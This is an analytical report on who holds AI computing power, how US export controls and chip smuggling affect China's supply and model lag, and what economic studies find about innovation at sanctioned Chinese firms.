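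Epoch AI does not count smuggled chips as Chinese. Nvidia sold those chips to somebody, so most are probably in the world total under the wrong owner. With about 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025, counting smuggled chips as Chinese would move one percentage point from other categories to China's share for every 200,000 H100-equivalents smuggled there. China's share also excludes capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, which counts towards the cloud company that owns the chips.

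The ownership data do not show where the chips are. A separate project uses satellite images and building permits to locate large data centres, but the 13 American sites in Epoch AI's *Five AI Data Centers Will Hit 1 GW in 2026* held only about 15 percent of the world's stock in late 2025. The ownership data and Pilz and colleagues' map cover different systems at different dates, so it would be a mistake to combine them. For example, China has 15 percent of capacity on the map and about 5 percent in the ownership data, but the difference doesn't mean that foreigners own two-thirds of the chips in China.

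A chip that Nvidia has sold may not be running yet. About 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of 2025 if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six. The median estimates for the five developers add up to 6.1 million, which is 38 percent of the larger figure and 51 percent of the smaller.

Comparisons of who holds computing power also depend on the unit used. Between the second quarters of 2025 and 2026, the world's stock of AI chips grew 2.6 times in peak 8-bit operations, the basis of the H100-equivalent. It grew 4.6 times on a new Epoch AI index of how many requests the chips could serve at once, according to the Russian news report *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026). The index accounts for memory and the speed of connections between chips. Nvidia's recent Blackwell chips made up 50 percent of the stock on the older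 measure and about 73 percent on the new one, so a country without them would look considerably further behind on the new index. Neither unit measures actual performance. When Epoch AI tested the index on one model, a leading Blackwell chip produced about half the predicted output.

### Calculating concentration

A combined share such as 71 percent doesn't show how power is divided within the group. The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI) does, because squaring the shares gives the largest ones extra weight:

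HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

Here s₁ is the first participant's percentage share, s₂ the second's, and so on. Five companies that split 71 percent equally add about 1,010 points to the index, while a single company with 71 percent adds 5,041. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized companies that would produce the same value.

The estimates of use by frontier developers make a convenient example. Their total is 6,127,000 H100-equivalents.

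| Developer | Share of the five | Share squared |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 28.4% | 809 |
| Google DeepMind | 25.8% | 668 |
| Anthropic | 19.4% | 377 |
| Meta | 16.3% | 264 |
| SpaceXAI | 10.0% | 101 |
| Total | 100% | 2,219 |

The result is equivalent to about four and a half equal developers. US competition agencies treat a market with a Herfindahl-Hirschman index above 1,800 as highly concentrated, so this one would qualify. Any market with five participants would also qualify, because even five equal shares give an index of 2,000.

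If the market is instead all 16 million H100-equivalents in operation, the same five developers contribute only about 325 points to the index. The index stays close to 325 if thousands of small users share the remaining 62 percent, but it is about 4,130 if one company uses all of it. An analyst who reports an HHI should therefore say what the market includes and how the calculation treats participants whose shares are unknown.

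The index can also rise without any change in ownership. In 2026 SpaceXAI agreed to rent Anthropic its Colossus 1 data centre, which has about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Counting that capacity under Anthropic instead of SpaceXAI in the table raises the index from 2,219 to about 2,360.

### The supply chain on one index

Akimitsu applies the HHI to each stage of AI production, using figures as of July 2026.

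| Stage | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|
| Use of frontier models | 19% (top company) | about 1,150 |
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three) | 1,410 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three) | 2,030 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top company) | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 |
| Extreme-ultraviolet machines | 100% (ASML) | about 10,000 |

Concentration is low among the companies that sell models and cloud services and very high among their suppliers' suppliers. For minerals, at the far end of the supply chain, Akimitsu compares countries instead of firms. China produces 99 percent of the world's primary gallium, a metal that chipmakers need, so gallium's concentration index is 9,804.

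Akimitsu squares the share of each participant that a source names and adds the squares, leaving out the small unnamed participants, so each result is a minimum. The 8,100 for packaging is the square of TSMC's 90 percent share. If a single rival held the other 10 percent, the figure would be 8,200, so the omission hardly matters here. It matters much more in a market like the one above, where unnamed participants hold 62 percent. Akimitsu also grades each figure, from "measured" for official counts down to "proxy" for stand-ins.

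Both low figures at the top of the table are proxies. The figure for models comes from a single day's traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes developers' requests to many different models, so it excludes people who use ChatGPT directly. The cloud figure measures revenue from all cloud infrastructure, not just AI chips. Concentration in AI computing specifically could be higher. Google holds a quarter of the world's AI chips and the other four hyperscalers hold a combined 46 percent, which gives a concentration index of at least about 1,150 before counting anyone else's share.

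Even the market shares of AI chip makers depend on how the market is defined. Akimitsu cites analysts' estimates that one firm, evidently Nvidia, supplies about 86 percent of the market. Epoch AI estimates that Google's own chips make up almost 4 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold or delivered, or about 20 percent. These shares total more than 100 percent, so they cannot both be right about the same market. The 86 percent figure probably measures revenue or leaves out chips that a company designs for its own use.

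The index is a poor measure of what a concentrated supplier could do. Gallium, for example, is a negligible part of a chip's cost. Doubling the price of an input that makes up 0.1 percent of a product's cost raises the total by only about 0.1 percent, but a seller that stops deliveries can halt production. Akimitsu accepts that a high index doesn't prove that a supplier can raise prices, because buyers may be powerful too or new suppliers may find it easy to enter.

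The index also doesn't show who holds which share. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 frontier models in Akimitsu's sample and American ones released 68. Swapping those two counts would leave the index unchanged, but the difference would matter most to a US official judging export controls. In the study, the index by country rose from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026, but the 2026 figure is based on only 23 models released by July. The 2025 counts imply an index of a little over 4,000, so much of the apparent rise depends on half a year's releases.

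### Why a rise in concentration proves little

The hyperscalers' share grew by eight percentage points while US export controls were in force, but Epoch AI's series cannot show that the controls caused the growth. The series begins in 2024, more than a year after the October 2022 controls, because the data on Google's chips go back only to 2023.

Older data show that large companies were gaining share well before the controls. Pilz and colleagues found that companies' share of AI supercomputer performance rose from 40 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2025, as governments and universities fell behind. Ordinary computing also shifted toward large companies. Businesses' own data centres fell from 56 percent of the world's data-centre capacity in 2018 to 32 percent in 2026, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Hyperscale Data Centers to Reach 67% of Global Capacity by 2031* (2026). Hyperscalers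 now control 48 percent.

Rising costs probably explain much of this. The hardware cost of a leading AI supercomputer grew 1.9-fold each year, reaching $7 billion in March 2025. At that rate, $1 billion would have bought about half of a leading system in March 2023 but only a seventh of one two years later. The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout* reports that even the richest companies' infrastructure spending is growing faster than their operating cash flow, at about 70 percent a year compared with about 23 percent. Few smaller companies could match such spending, regardless of export rules.

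OpenAI launched ChatGPT less than two months after the October 2022 export controls, and Nvidia's AI sales more than quadrupled in 2023. Timing alone therefore can't show whether a change in AI computing around then was due to the controls or to ChatGPT's launch.

### Comparisons that can help

If Chinese companies buy fewer chips, everyone else's share of the total rises, even if nothing changes among the other owners. Analysts can check for this effect by leaving Chinese companies, the restricted buyers, out of the total. At the end of 2025, the five hyperscalers held 71 percent of all chips, or about 75 percent of those that Chinese companies did not own. The loss of Chinese buyers could explain the entire rise in the hyperscalers' share since early 2024 only if Chinese companies held about 16 percent of all chips at that time. If they held less, the hyperscalers also gained on owners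 outside China, and that gain needs another explanation.

Another way to estimate a restriction's effect is to compare AI chips with equipment the rules do not cover, such as ordinary servers. Suppose, with invented figures, that the HHI for owners of AI chips rose by 200 points in the two years before a restriction and by 350 in the two years after. Over the same periods, the HHI for owners of servers rose by 100 points and then by 200. The increase for AI chips grew by 150 points, but the increase for servers grew by 100 without any restriction, so the restriction might explain only 50 points of the 350-point rise. Even 50 could be too high, since a boom in AI raises demand for AI chips more than for servers.

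Comparing countries is harder because business moves between them. The November 2026 rule requires licences for chips going to Malaysia but not to every country nearby. If Malaysia loses 10,000 chips and a neighbour not covered by the rule gains them, the difference between the two countries changes by 20,000, twice Malaysia's actual loss. Analysts should either choose a comparison country where displaced customers are unlikely to go or add up the chips across the whole region.

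Companies near a legal threshold can also be informative. The requirement for a data-centre licence begins at the 759th H100, a point where large capital costs do not suddenly rise. If many data centres begin to stop just short of 759 chips for Chinese customers, the rule is the obvious explanation. However, operators who choose to stop there may differ from those who continue, so comparing the two groups' later growth would not give a clean estimate of the licence's burden.

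## How much computing power and time a restricted country loses

Chinese developers get their computing power by legally importing foreign chips, buying smuggled ones, buying chips designed in China, or renting capacity in data centres abroad. If one of these channels closes, they lose only the computing power they cannot replace through the other three. The loss therefore depends on how large each channel is and how fast the others can grow.

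### Counting the four channels

ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, published in April 2026, has an estimate for each channel, in H100-equivalents.

| Channel | Central estimate | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500–1,345,000 | 16% |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1,100,000 | 32% |
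| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000–1,800,000 | 36% |
| Total | about 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | 100% |

The estimate for legal imports is the most reliable, because the sellers are public companies whose accounts show roughly what they sold to China. ChinaTalk's estimate for rented capacity is the least reliable, because it comes from a simulation that combines known projects with a guess about undiscovered ones. ChinaTalk asked the four largest American cloud companies how much of their capacity serves Chinese customers, but none would say.

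ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the computing that China's models need for training and for answering users, and again arrived at about 2.8 million H100-equivalents. This agreement is limited confirmation because the second method depends on what share of China's chips is working at any moment, which the analyst put at 20 percent, with a plausible range of 10 to 30. If the total is inversely proportional to that share, it would be about 5.6 million at 10 percent and about 1.9 million at 30 percent.

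The 16 percent figure for legal imports also understates how much they add to China's capacity to serve customers, because it is measured in H100-equivalents. Chinese customers bought about 1.5 million H20s, the chip that Nvidia designed to comply with the 2023 rules. These count as only 224,000 H100-equivalents because the H20 is slow at arithmetic, but it has plenty of fast memory, and ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than an H100 at answering users' requests.

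Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) has a higher central estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through 2025, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. One calculation, based on court cases and press investigations, gave about 530,000. A separate one, based on the number of sellers in China and how much they sell, gave about 700,000. Publicly alleged cases alone add up to almost 300,000. The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that is detected, for which the researchers considered values from 10 to 80 percent.

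Epoch AI's central estimate is 466,000 smuggled chips and ChinaTalk's is 378,000. They differ more on the quality of the chips, because Epoch AI assumes that more of them were recent Blackwell models, each of which counts as well over one H100, and sometimes as several. Trade statistics offer a partial check on these estimates. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. In the largest alleged smuggling case, $2.5 billion of servers contained the equivalent of about 141,000 H100s. At the same prices, the $3.2 billion gap in the trade records would amount to about 180,000 H100-equivalents. That is below the bottom of Epoch AI's range, but it covers only trade with Malaysia.

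### Why the published shares disagree

The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, estimates that rented capacity makes up 24 percent of China's AI computing power and smuggled chips another 22 percent, according to Korea JoongAng Daily's *U.S. shuts China's back door to Nvidia chips*. Hutong Research, an independent Chinese advisory firm, puts the rented share at roughly 30 percent, according to The Straits Times' *Jensen Huang is back*. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November 2026, uses a new model to estimate that share at about a fifth.

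| Estimate | Rented share | Smuggled share | Total, H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChinaTalk, April 2026 | 36% | 16% | 2.8 million |
| Institute for Progress, 2026 | 24% | 22% | 4.6 million |
| Hutong Research, November 2026 | about 30% | not given | not given |
| ChinaTalk, November 2026 | about 20% | not given | not given |
| Epoch AI, end of 2025 | left out | about a third | about 2 million |

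Much of the disagreement comes from what each total includes. Epoch AI's "third" is a share of the chips inside China, excluding rented capacity. If Epoch AI's estimate of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents replaces ChinaTalk's 452,000 in the April count, smuggled chips make up 22 percent of the new total, the same share as in the Institute for Progress estimate.

Estimates of the rented share also depend on their date, because the total is growing quickly. ChinaTalk's estimate fell from 36 percent in April to about 20 percent in November because the newer model has a larger total, not because Chinese companies gave up rented chips. The November article puts rented capacity in large clusters alone at roughly 1.2 million H100-equivalents, more than the whole rented pool in the April estimate.

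Another common mistake is to confuse a share of the total with an addition to it. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (King, May 2026) estimated that rented American computing could already be increasing China's supply by over 60 percent. With a 60 percent increase, rented computing makes up about 38 percent of the new total, which is close to ChinaTalk's April figure.

China's own statistics are harder to compare. Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026) reports that the country had 1.59 million petaflops of "intelligent computing power" at the end of 2025. A petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second. The total equals about 1.6 million H100s if officials counted 16-bit operations but only 0.8 million if they counted 8-bit ones, and the article doesn't specify which. The total presumably excludes chips that Chinese companies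 rent abroad.

Training a leading model takes thousands of connected chips, and rented chips are more often in large clusters than Chinese-made ones are. ChinaTalk separately calculates that, among clusters big enough for such training, rented ones hold about a third of the capacity available to Chinese companies. This share may be the most useful one for judging the effect on new models, though ChinaTalk calls these numbers illustrative.

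### Whether Chinese chips can fill the gap

Huawei, the largest Chinese maker of AI chips, accounts for 78 percent of the domestic computing power in ChinaTalk's April count. In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that Huawei would make 1.5 million AI chips that year, equal in computing power to 880,000 H100s, and that Nvidia would make 5.9 million, equal to 23 million H100s. By this estimate, Huawei would produce a little under 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, or 6 percent at the end of the uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei.

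Huawei can make up for lost rentals only by producing more chips than it would have without the restriction. A year's production of 880,000 H100-equivalents is still nearly as much as Chinese companies rent abroad, but they would have bought those chips anyway. Huawei has little room to increase output in the short term. The Straits Times cites a Maybank analyst who says that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, is running at 98 percent of capacity and that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the latest chips.

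Memory is the tightest limit. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million units of foreign high-bandwidth memory before the United States restricted sales in December 2024. Epoch AI expects that stock to run out in 2026. Only about 240,000 of Huawei's 1.5 million chips that year would contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. Half of the 1.5 million would use slower memory, and the rest would depend on foreign memory from the stockpile or from smugglers. Huawei could make about a million H100-equivalents in 2028 using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, while Nvidia might make nearly 100 million.

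Controls on chipmaking equipment would limit the chips Huawei can make even if it had more memory. China cannot buy the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, and Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese-made versions until after 2030. TSMC can therefore fit about twice as many transistors as SMIC into the same area, and Epoch AI expects that advantage to last through the decade.

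Epoch AI separates the effects of memory controls and equipment controls by comparing Nvidia's output with what Huawei could make using only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. In 2026 Nvidia has 73 times as much usable memory and gets 2.7 times as much computing power from each gigabyte, so its output is nearly 200 times as large. By 2028 it has only 11 times as much memory but gets nine times as much computing power per gigabyte, so its output is still about 100 times as large. Memory controls account for most of the gap at first, but by 2028 the effect of equipment controls is almost as large.

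Software further reduces the value of Chinese chips. DeepSeek once tried to train a model on Huawei's chips with Huawei engineers on site, but failed to complete the run and went back to Nvidia. It is now training its next flagship, V5, on Huawei chips, according to people cited in a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. If that succeeds, Huawei's chips will be more valuable to developers, but it won't increase the number Huawei makes.

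Legal imports could fill much of the gap if the US and Chinese governments both allowed them. Reuters reported on 5 November 2026 that Beijing had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200 chips waiting in Hong Kong. Since an H200 has about the same processing speed as an H100, that shipment would replace roughly half of the rented capacity. Estimates of the harm done by US rules should therefore exclude the part of the shortage that results from Beijing's decision.

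### From lost chips to lost months

Developers keep finding ways to get the same result with less computing power, so a country that loses chips can reach a given level of AI later by waiting for more efficient methods. Let g be the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and s the share of computing power that remains. After d years, efficiency has improved by g multiplied by itself d times, or gᵈ. The country has made up for its loss when gᵈ = 1/s, which gives

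delay in years = ln(1/s) / ln(g)

where ln is the natural logarithm. If efficiency triples each year, losing 24 percent of computing power leaves s = 0.76, and the delay is 0.274 / 1.099 = 0.25 years, or three months. The table gives delays in months for other losses and rates.

| Computing power lost | g = 2 | g = 3 | g = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3.9 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 24% | 4.8 | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| 30% | 6.2 | 3.9 | 2.7 |
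| 46% | 10.7 | 6.7 | 4.6 |

The November 2026 estimates of the rented share range from 20 to 30 percent, which changes the delay by about six weeks if efficiency triples each year (g = 3). The value of g matters more. Losing 30 percent of its computing power delays a country by more than six months if efficiency doubles each year, but by less than three months if it grows fivefold.

The bottom row combines the Institute for Progress's shares for rented and smuggled chips. It is an upper limit on the loss that policy could cause, because smuggled chips already in China will keep working whatever BIS does. Better enforcement can stop new deliveries, so the loss from smuggled chips would build up over several years.

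### Where the formula misleads

Companies rarely lose a whole channel at once. Some data centres will get licences, others will break the rule, and the exclusion for recommendation systems could cover a lot of capacity. ChinaTalk notes that DayOne, which runs the two largest sites used by Chinese tenants in Johor, gets 69 percent of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance. If the rule stops only half of China's rentals, the loss is 12 percent rather than 24, and the delay at g = 3 is about six weeks. If it stops all of them, and they make up a third of the capacity suitable for leading models, the delay for those models is more than four months.

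The share lost also changes over time. Before the rule, the Institute for Progress projected that China's total would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, including an increase in rented capacity from 1 million to 2.8 million, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*. If China lost all its rented capacity and replaced none of it, it would have 3.6 million in 2026 and 6 million in 2027. The loss would rise from 22 percent to 32 percent, and the delay at g = 3 from under three months to more than four. A measurement in early 2027 would miss the growth that the rule prevented.

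ChinaTalk's six-month estimate instead measures how much later Chinese companies will have a given amount of hardware, leaving out improvements in efficiency. In its model, stopping another 10 percentage points of rented computing adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. A six-month delay would mean that the rule stops roughly half of rented computing.

The Institute for Progress projects that without rentals, China's stock would grow by two-thirds in a year, from 3.6 million to 6 million. If it kept growing at that pace, it would reach 8.8 million about nine months late. But if efficiency also tripled each year, the combined gain from hardware and efficiency would be fivefold a year, and China would make up the same shortfall in about three months. In that case, treating nine months of compute as nine months of AI progress would overstate the delay threefold.

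The gap between two countries also depends on how fast the rival advances, so none of these delays measures it. In a hypothetical case, the rival has four times the restricted country's effective computing power (hardware multiplied by efficiency). The rival's effective computing power grows eightfold a year, and the restricted country's grows fivefold. Today the restricted country is where its rival was eight months ago. Two years later it is more than 13 months behind, although it has lost no chips. If it had lost 24 percent of its hardware at the start, it would be about a month and a half further behind at both dates. Over several years, slower growth in a country's chip supply can therefore set it back more than a one-time loss of a quarter of its chips.

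The most doubtful assumption is that g stays constant, because developers find better methods by running experiments, which also require chips. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). If a 24 percent loss of computing power also slowed the yearly gain in efficiency from a factor of 3 to 2.5, the country would reach its original one-year target six months late instead of three, and its two-year target more than eight months late. But scarcity also gives developers a reason to look harder for ways to use less computing power, as DeepSeek has done, and they can adopt methods that others have published.

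### What has happened since November 2026

Tencent and Alibaba both responded within days. On 18 November 2026, Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that reduced access to computing power could make a future generation of its Hunyuan model take longer to develop. The next day, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said the company might scale back its long-term target for expanding data centres. Neither man estimated a delay in months.

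Zhipu AI had planned to release its next model, GLM-5.5, in November. Reuters reported that the new restrictions could delay it until the first quarter of 2027 or later. A delay of two to four months would be close to the formula's result, but it would be weak evidence for the formula, because developers normally do most of a model's training well before release and existing data centres had until February to get licences. The rule could have delayed a November model only by disrupting the last stages of training, reducing the capacity to serve users, or prompting data centres to drop Chinese customers early.

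Cancelled contracts are firmer evidence. Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million lease in Indonesia, The Information reported. Tencent lost a deal to rent 100,000 chips from Oracle, reportedly for five years. Oracle withdrew in early November after US officials objected, according to ChinaTalk, so that loss came before the rule. By late November Asia had spare rental capacity, according to a Bloomberg report cited in Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*. Chinese developers were short of chips at the same time, as one would expect if the restrictions had cut them off from their suppliers.

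The limits that companies place on users are harder to interpret. Since mid-November DeepSeek has restricted its chatbot, including the length of documents it will read, because the company was moving computing power to training. A company can thus protect a new model from a shortage by giving customers less. But Moonshot had already suspended new subscriptions in July, shortly after releasing Kimi K3, and apologised for limiting usage in October. Engineers at DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba told the Wall Street Journal that research had slowed repeatedly over the past year, partly for lack of computing power. The November rule did not cause those shortages, which may be due to earlier controls, a surge in demand or both.

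### How far Chinese models trail

Analysts measure China's lag by finding when an American model first scored as well as China's best model does now. Using an index that combines many capability tests, Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months since 2023, with the lag ranging from four to 14 months. In December 2026, ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* put the lag at six to seven months.

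Estimates of the lag are slightly shorter for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In July 2026, according to NDTV's *Chinese AI Is Catching Up To The US Faster Than Before*, the UK's AI Security Institute found that the best of these models matched closed models released four to seven months earlier. For most of 2025 the gap had been six to ten months. In September, Mozilla estimated the gap at three to six months. The leading open-weight models are mostly Chinese, so these figures overlap with those for China, but an American open-weight release could shorten the open-weight lag without any Chinese progress.

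Rankings on a single day can mislead in either direction. Kimi K3 ranked third in the world in July on the Artificial Analysis index, another combined test, and ninth by mid-September, according to Associated Press' *As the World Debates the Risks of AI* (2026). In late November the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 on the index, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65. Artificial Analysis had changed its tests in the meantime, so part of the wider gap may come from the new method.

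Copying keeps a restricted country's lag short. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the answers of a stronger one, which saves some of the expensive trial and error that produced those answers. ChinaTalk estimates that China would be 13 to 14 months behind if its developers could not learn from American ones through distillation, published research, leaks and similar routes. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft also thinks the gap could almost double without distillation, according to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*.

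This makes the effect of the November rule hard to measure. Anthropic says its new defences have cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99 percent. Tom's Hardware relays an estimate that the lag could grow to nine months, but that growth would reflect both the loss of computing power and the difficulty of copying. Analysts could separate the two causes by comparing Chinese developers who relied heavily on rented chips with those who had their own, since better defences against distillation would affect both groups.

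### A lasting lead or a postponement

80,000 Hours' *China’s AI runs on American chips* points out that the United States has about 16 times as much AI computing power as China, yet its best models are only about six months ahead. The lag shows how soon China can do what the United States can do, while the amount of computing power limits how much of it each country can do at once. If two countries had equally good models, the one with 16 times as many chips could run roughly 16 times as many AI programmers or serve 16 times as many customers. A restriction can therefore weaken a country considerably even if it delays the country's best model by only three months.

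In *AI and the American Dream*, his testimony to the US Senate, David Feith (2026) of the Hudson Institute argued that controls preserve the US lead. He said that Huawei is falling further behind Nvidia because of them, and that Chinese companies' complaints and smuggling show how much they hurt. The complaints are evidence that the controls hurt, but not of how the two countries would compare without them. Feith's stronger evidence is lithography, where the United States and the Netherlands have blocked sales of the most advanced machines since 2019 and China still has no substitute. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, claims that tighter controls together with action against distillation could lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months. The lower end is close to ChinaTalk's estimate for a China that could not follow, and it depends at least as much on preventing distillation as on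 restricting chips.

Others argue that the controls give China a reason to build a chip industry that the United States cannot cut off. A scholar who advises the Chinese government told The Straits Times that the curbs give the country a "window period" to grow. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* forecasts that foreign limits will stop constraining China's supply of AI processors in 2027 or 2028, and notes that Huawei's quarterly revenue from these processors grew almost fourteenfold between late 2023 and late 2025. Feith replies that Beijing's drive for self-reliance is older than the controls, and that China came to dominate solar panels and batteries without such controls. If he is right, selling China more chips would not have prevented it from building its own chip industry, but could still have slowed that industry by taking customers from Huawei.

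The production figures support Feith's view for the rest of this decade. Revenue can grow fast from a low base while output remains far behind. Epoch AI also considered an optimistic case in which China's capacity to make high-bandwidth memory grows eighteenfold by the end of 2030. Huawei would make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents that year, less than a fifth of what Nvidia might make in 2028. The estimate depends on Chinese factories staying several years behind in lithography, so a Chinese breakthrough in lithography would change it.

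China could match the United States in AI models sooner than in chips. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, observes that building a leading model depends on the computing power in a single project, and American chips are spread across many companies. Even if China lost a quarter of its national supply of chips, it could give its best developer more than before by taking chips from everyone else. That would help it train one strong model but leave fewer chips to run the model for the rest of the country.

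## Whether firms that are cut off innovate more or less

Any forecast of how quickly China will catch up depends on how its firms respond to losing American technology. The loss could push them to invent replacements, in which case a restriction could strengthen the industry it targets. It could also take away the tools and partners they need for research, which would hurt their future products as well as their present ones. Economists have looked for both effects among Chinese firms, and their results conflict.

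### Two opposed predictions

The economist John Hicks argued that when an input becomes more expensive, firms look for inventions that let them use less of it. An export control can cut off the input entirely, which also creates customers for anyone who can make a substitute. Suppose a Chinese engineering firm could develop a machine tool for $20 million and build each one for $900,000. While buyers can get a better American machine for $1 million, they will pay only $800,000 for the Chinese one, so the firm never starts. If an export control blocks the American machine and buyers will pay $1.2 million for the Chinese one, the firm earns $300,000 on each and recovers its development costs with the 67th sale.

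Réka Juhász found that a trade blockade during the Napoleonic Wars similarly led French firms to adopt mechanised cotton spinning, with lasting effects on industry (cited in Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries*). But those firms adopted machines that already existed, which is easier than inventing new ones.

Hayakawa and Yang (2025), in *Technology Sanction and Firm R&D*, explain why a restriction could reduce innovation. Chinese firms generally use imported technology alongside their own research, not in place of it, so losing a key component can interrupt projects. The loss also raises costs and cuts the profits that pay for research.

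Both predictions can be true for different firms. A company that relied on an American machine may do less research, while the engineering firm that builds a replacement does more. Estimates for customers and for suppliers therefore measure different effects, and neither measures the effect on the country as a whole.

### How difference-in-differences works

Most of the studies use difference-in-differences, the method behind the earlier comparison of AI chips with ordinary servers. Suppose firms that lost access to an import filed an average of 8 patents a year before a rule and 14 after it, while similar firms that kept access went from 9 to 13. The affected firms' average rose by six and the others' by four, so the estimated effect of the rule is two extra patents a year.

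Comparing patent gains at blacklisted firms and other firms isolates the effect of the blacklist only if both groups would have gained the same number of patents without it. Researchers can check whether the groups moved together in earlier years, but they can't observe what would have happened later without the blacklist. The assumption is most doubtful when officials choose the firms. Hayakawa and Yang found that the US government was more likely to blacklist productive firms with large subsidies, and those firms might have gained more patents anyway. Many researchers therefore match each blacklisted firm with an unlisted one that looked similar beforehand.

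Cutting off some firms may also affect the firms they are compared with, just as limits on Malaysia would affect its neighbours if they gained the chips it lost. For example, a firm that is cut off may hire extra engineers from a comparison firm, which leaves the country with the same number of engineers. The estimated effect on individual firms can therefore be large even if the whole economy changes little.

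### The 2007 rule on military uses

In June 2007 BIS began to require licences for certain goods if an exporter knew, or should have known, that they were for military use in China. The goods, which also had civilian uses, included jet engines, computer-controlled lathes, lasers and telecommunications equipment. Many American exporters could not tell which Chinese customers had links to the army, so they avoided any sale that looked risky.

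A draft of the rule covered 77 product groups, but BIS dropped 18 after public comments and a review. Liu and colleagues compared Chinese firms that had imported any of the remaining 59 before 2007 with firms that had imported only from the 18. This is a better comparison than most, because officials had considered restricting both sets of products. But BIS chose which products to drop partly based on whether China could get them elsewhere, so the products it kept were probably harder to replace.

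The rule reduced affected firms' imports of controlled goods, but these firms did more research. The value of the controlled goods they imported from the United States fell by 89.5 percent relative to the earlier average. Their imports of these goods from all countries fell by 55.4 percent, so other foreign suppliers did not make up the difference.

| Measure | Change in amount | Firms with any, before 2007 | Change in that share |
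|---|---|---|---|
| R&D spending | +49.1% | 32% | +3.6 points |
| Patent applications | +41.3% | 12% | +2.8 points |
| Applications related to controlled goods | +65.1% | 2% | +1.1 points |
| Other applications | +41.6% | 12% | +2.9 points |
| Active inventors | +30.4% | 14% | +2.3 points |

The percentages are large partly because these firms patented little to begin with. An increase of 41.3 percent is about one extra application a year for every ten firms. Most of the extra patents were unrelated to the controlled goods, which suggests that firms redesigned products or changed their business as well as trying to copy the goods they had lost access to. Even with this research, the rule reduced their sales by 3.4 percent relative to the comparison firms.

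Chinese suppliers of the controlled goods responded more narrowly. Their applications for related patents rose by 361 percent, but their other patents and R&D spending did not change significantly. The base was tiny here too, so a hundred suppliers would have gone from about two related applications a year to about nine.

The supplier figure may also be too high. The tax invoices that show who sold to whom begin in 2014, so the researchers had to assume that the same firms had traded with each other since 2000. Suppliers that tried to develop a controlled product and failed might have left the trade by 2014, so those that succeeded would be more likely to appear in the data.

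Liu and colleagues provide good evidence that private firms responded by innovating more, but almost no evidence about whether state-owned firms did. State-owned firms made up only 972 of more than 70,000 yearly observations. The estimated change in the share of these firms with any R&D spending was 0.7 percentage points, with a margin of error running from a fall of about 25 points to a rise of about 27.

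The evidence for an increase in patents is stronger than the evidence for an increase in R&D spending. When the researchers matched firms more closely on size, growth and earlier research, the increase in patents remained, but the increase in R&D spending was no longer statistically significant. Another method, which required firms with complete records, gave similar estimates with much more uncertainty. Patent applications that were later granted also increased, which makes it less likely that firms were merely filing copies of foreign inventions. The researchers leave open whether the patents led to lasting gains in productivity.

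### Studies of the Entity List

The Entity List is a US blacklist of foreign organisations. Exporters need a licence to send them most American goods and technology, and officials usually presume they should refuse.

The World Bank study *Technological Decoupling* (Cao, de Nicola and colleagues, 2024) found that blacklisting reduced innovation. The researchers identified 182 blacklisted Chinese firms in a worldwide patent database and based their main estimates on those blacklisted between 2013 and 2019. These firms filed 9.9 percent fewer patents than similar firms. The fall was 14.0 percent when the researchers gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

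The loss of American colleagues explains much of the decline in patents. Between 2002 and 2012, US inventors contributed to about a third of the Chinese patents granted through the main American, European and international systems. Blacklisted firms then worked with fewer Americans and turned to inventors in places such as Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The entire fall in patents came from firms that had worked with Americans before they were blacklisted, while the other blacklisted firms filed slightly more patents than expected.

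Firms with the most valuable patent collections in their industries lost less, as did firms in fields where China was already close to the United States. Unlisted firms in the same fields as leading blacklisted firms were also affected, filing somewhat fewer patents. According to the study's results section, patenting fell in fields that build on sanctioned technology and rose in fields that supply ideas to it. The conclusion reverses the two, so this finding deserves little weight until someone resolves the discrepancy.

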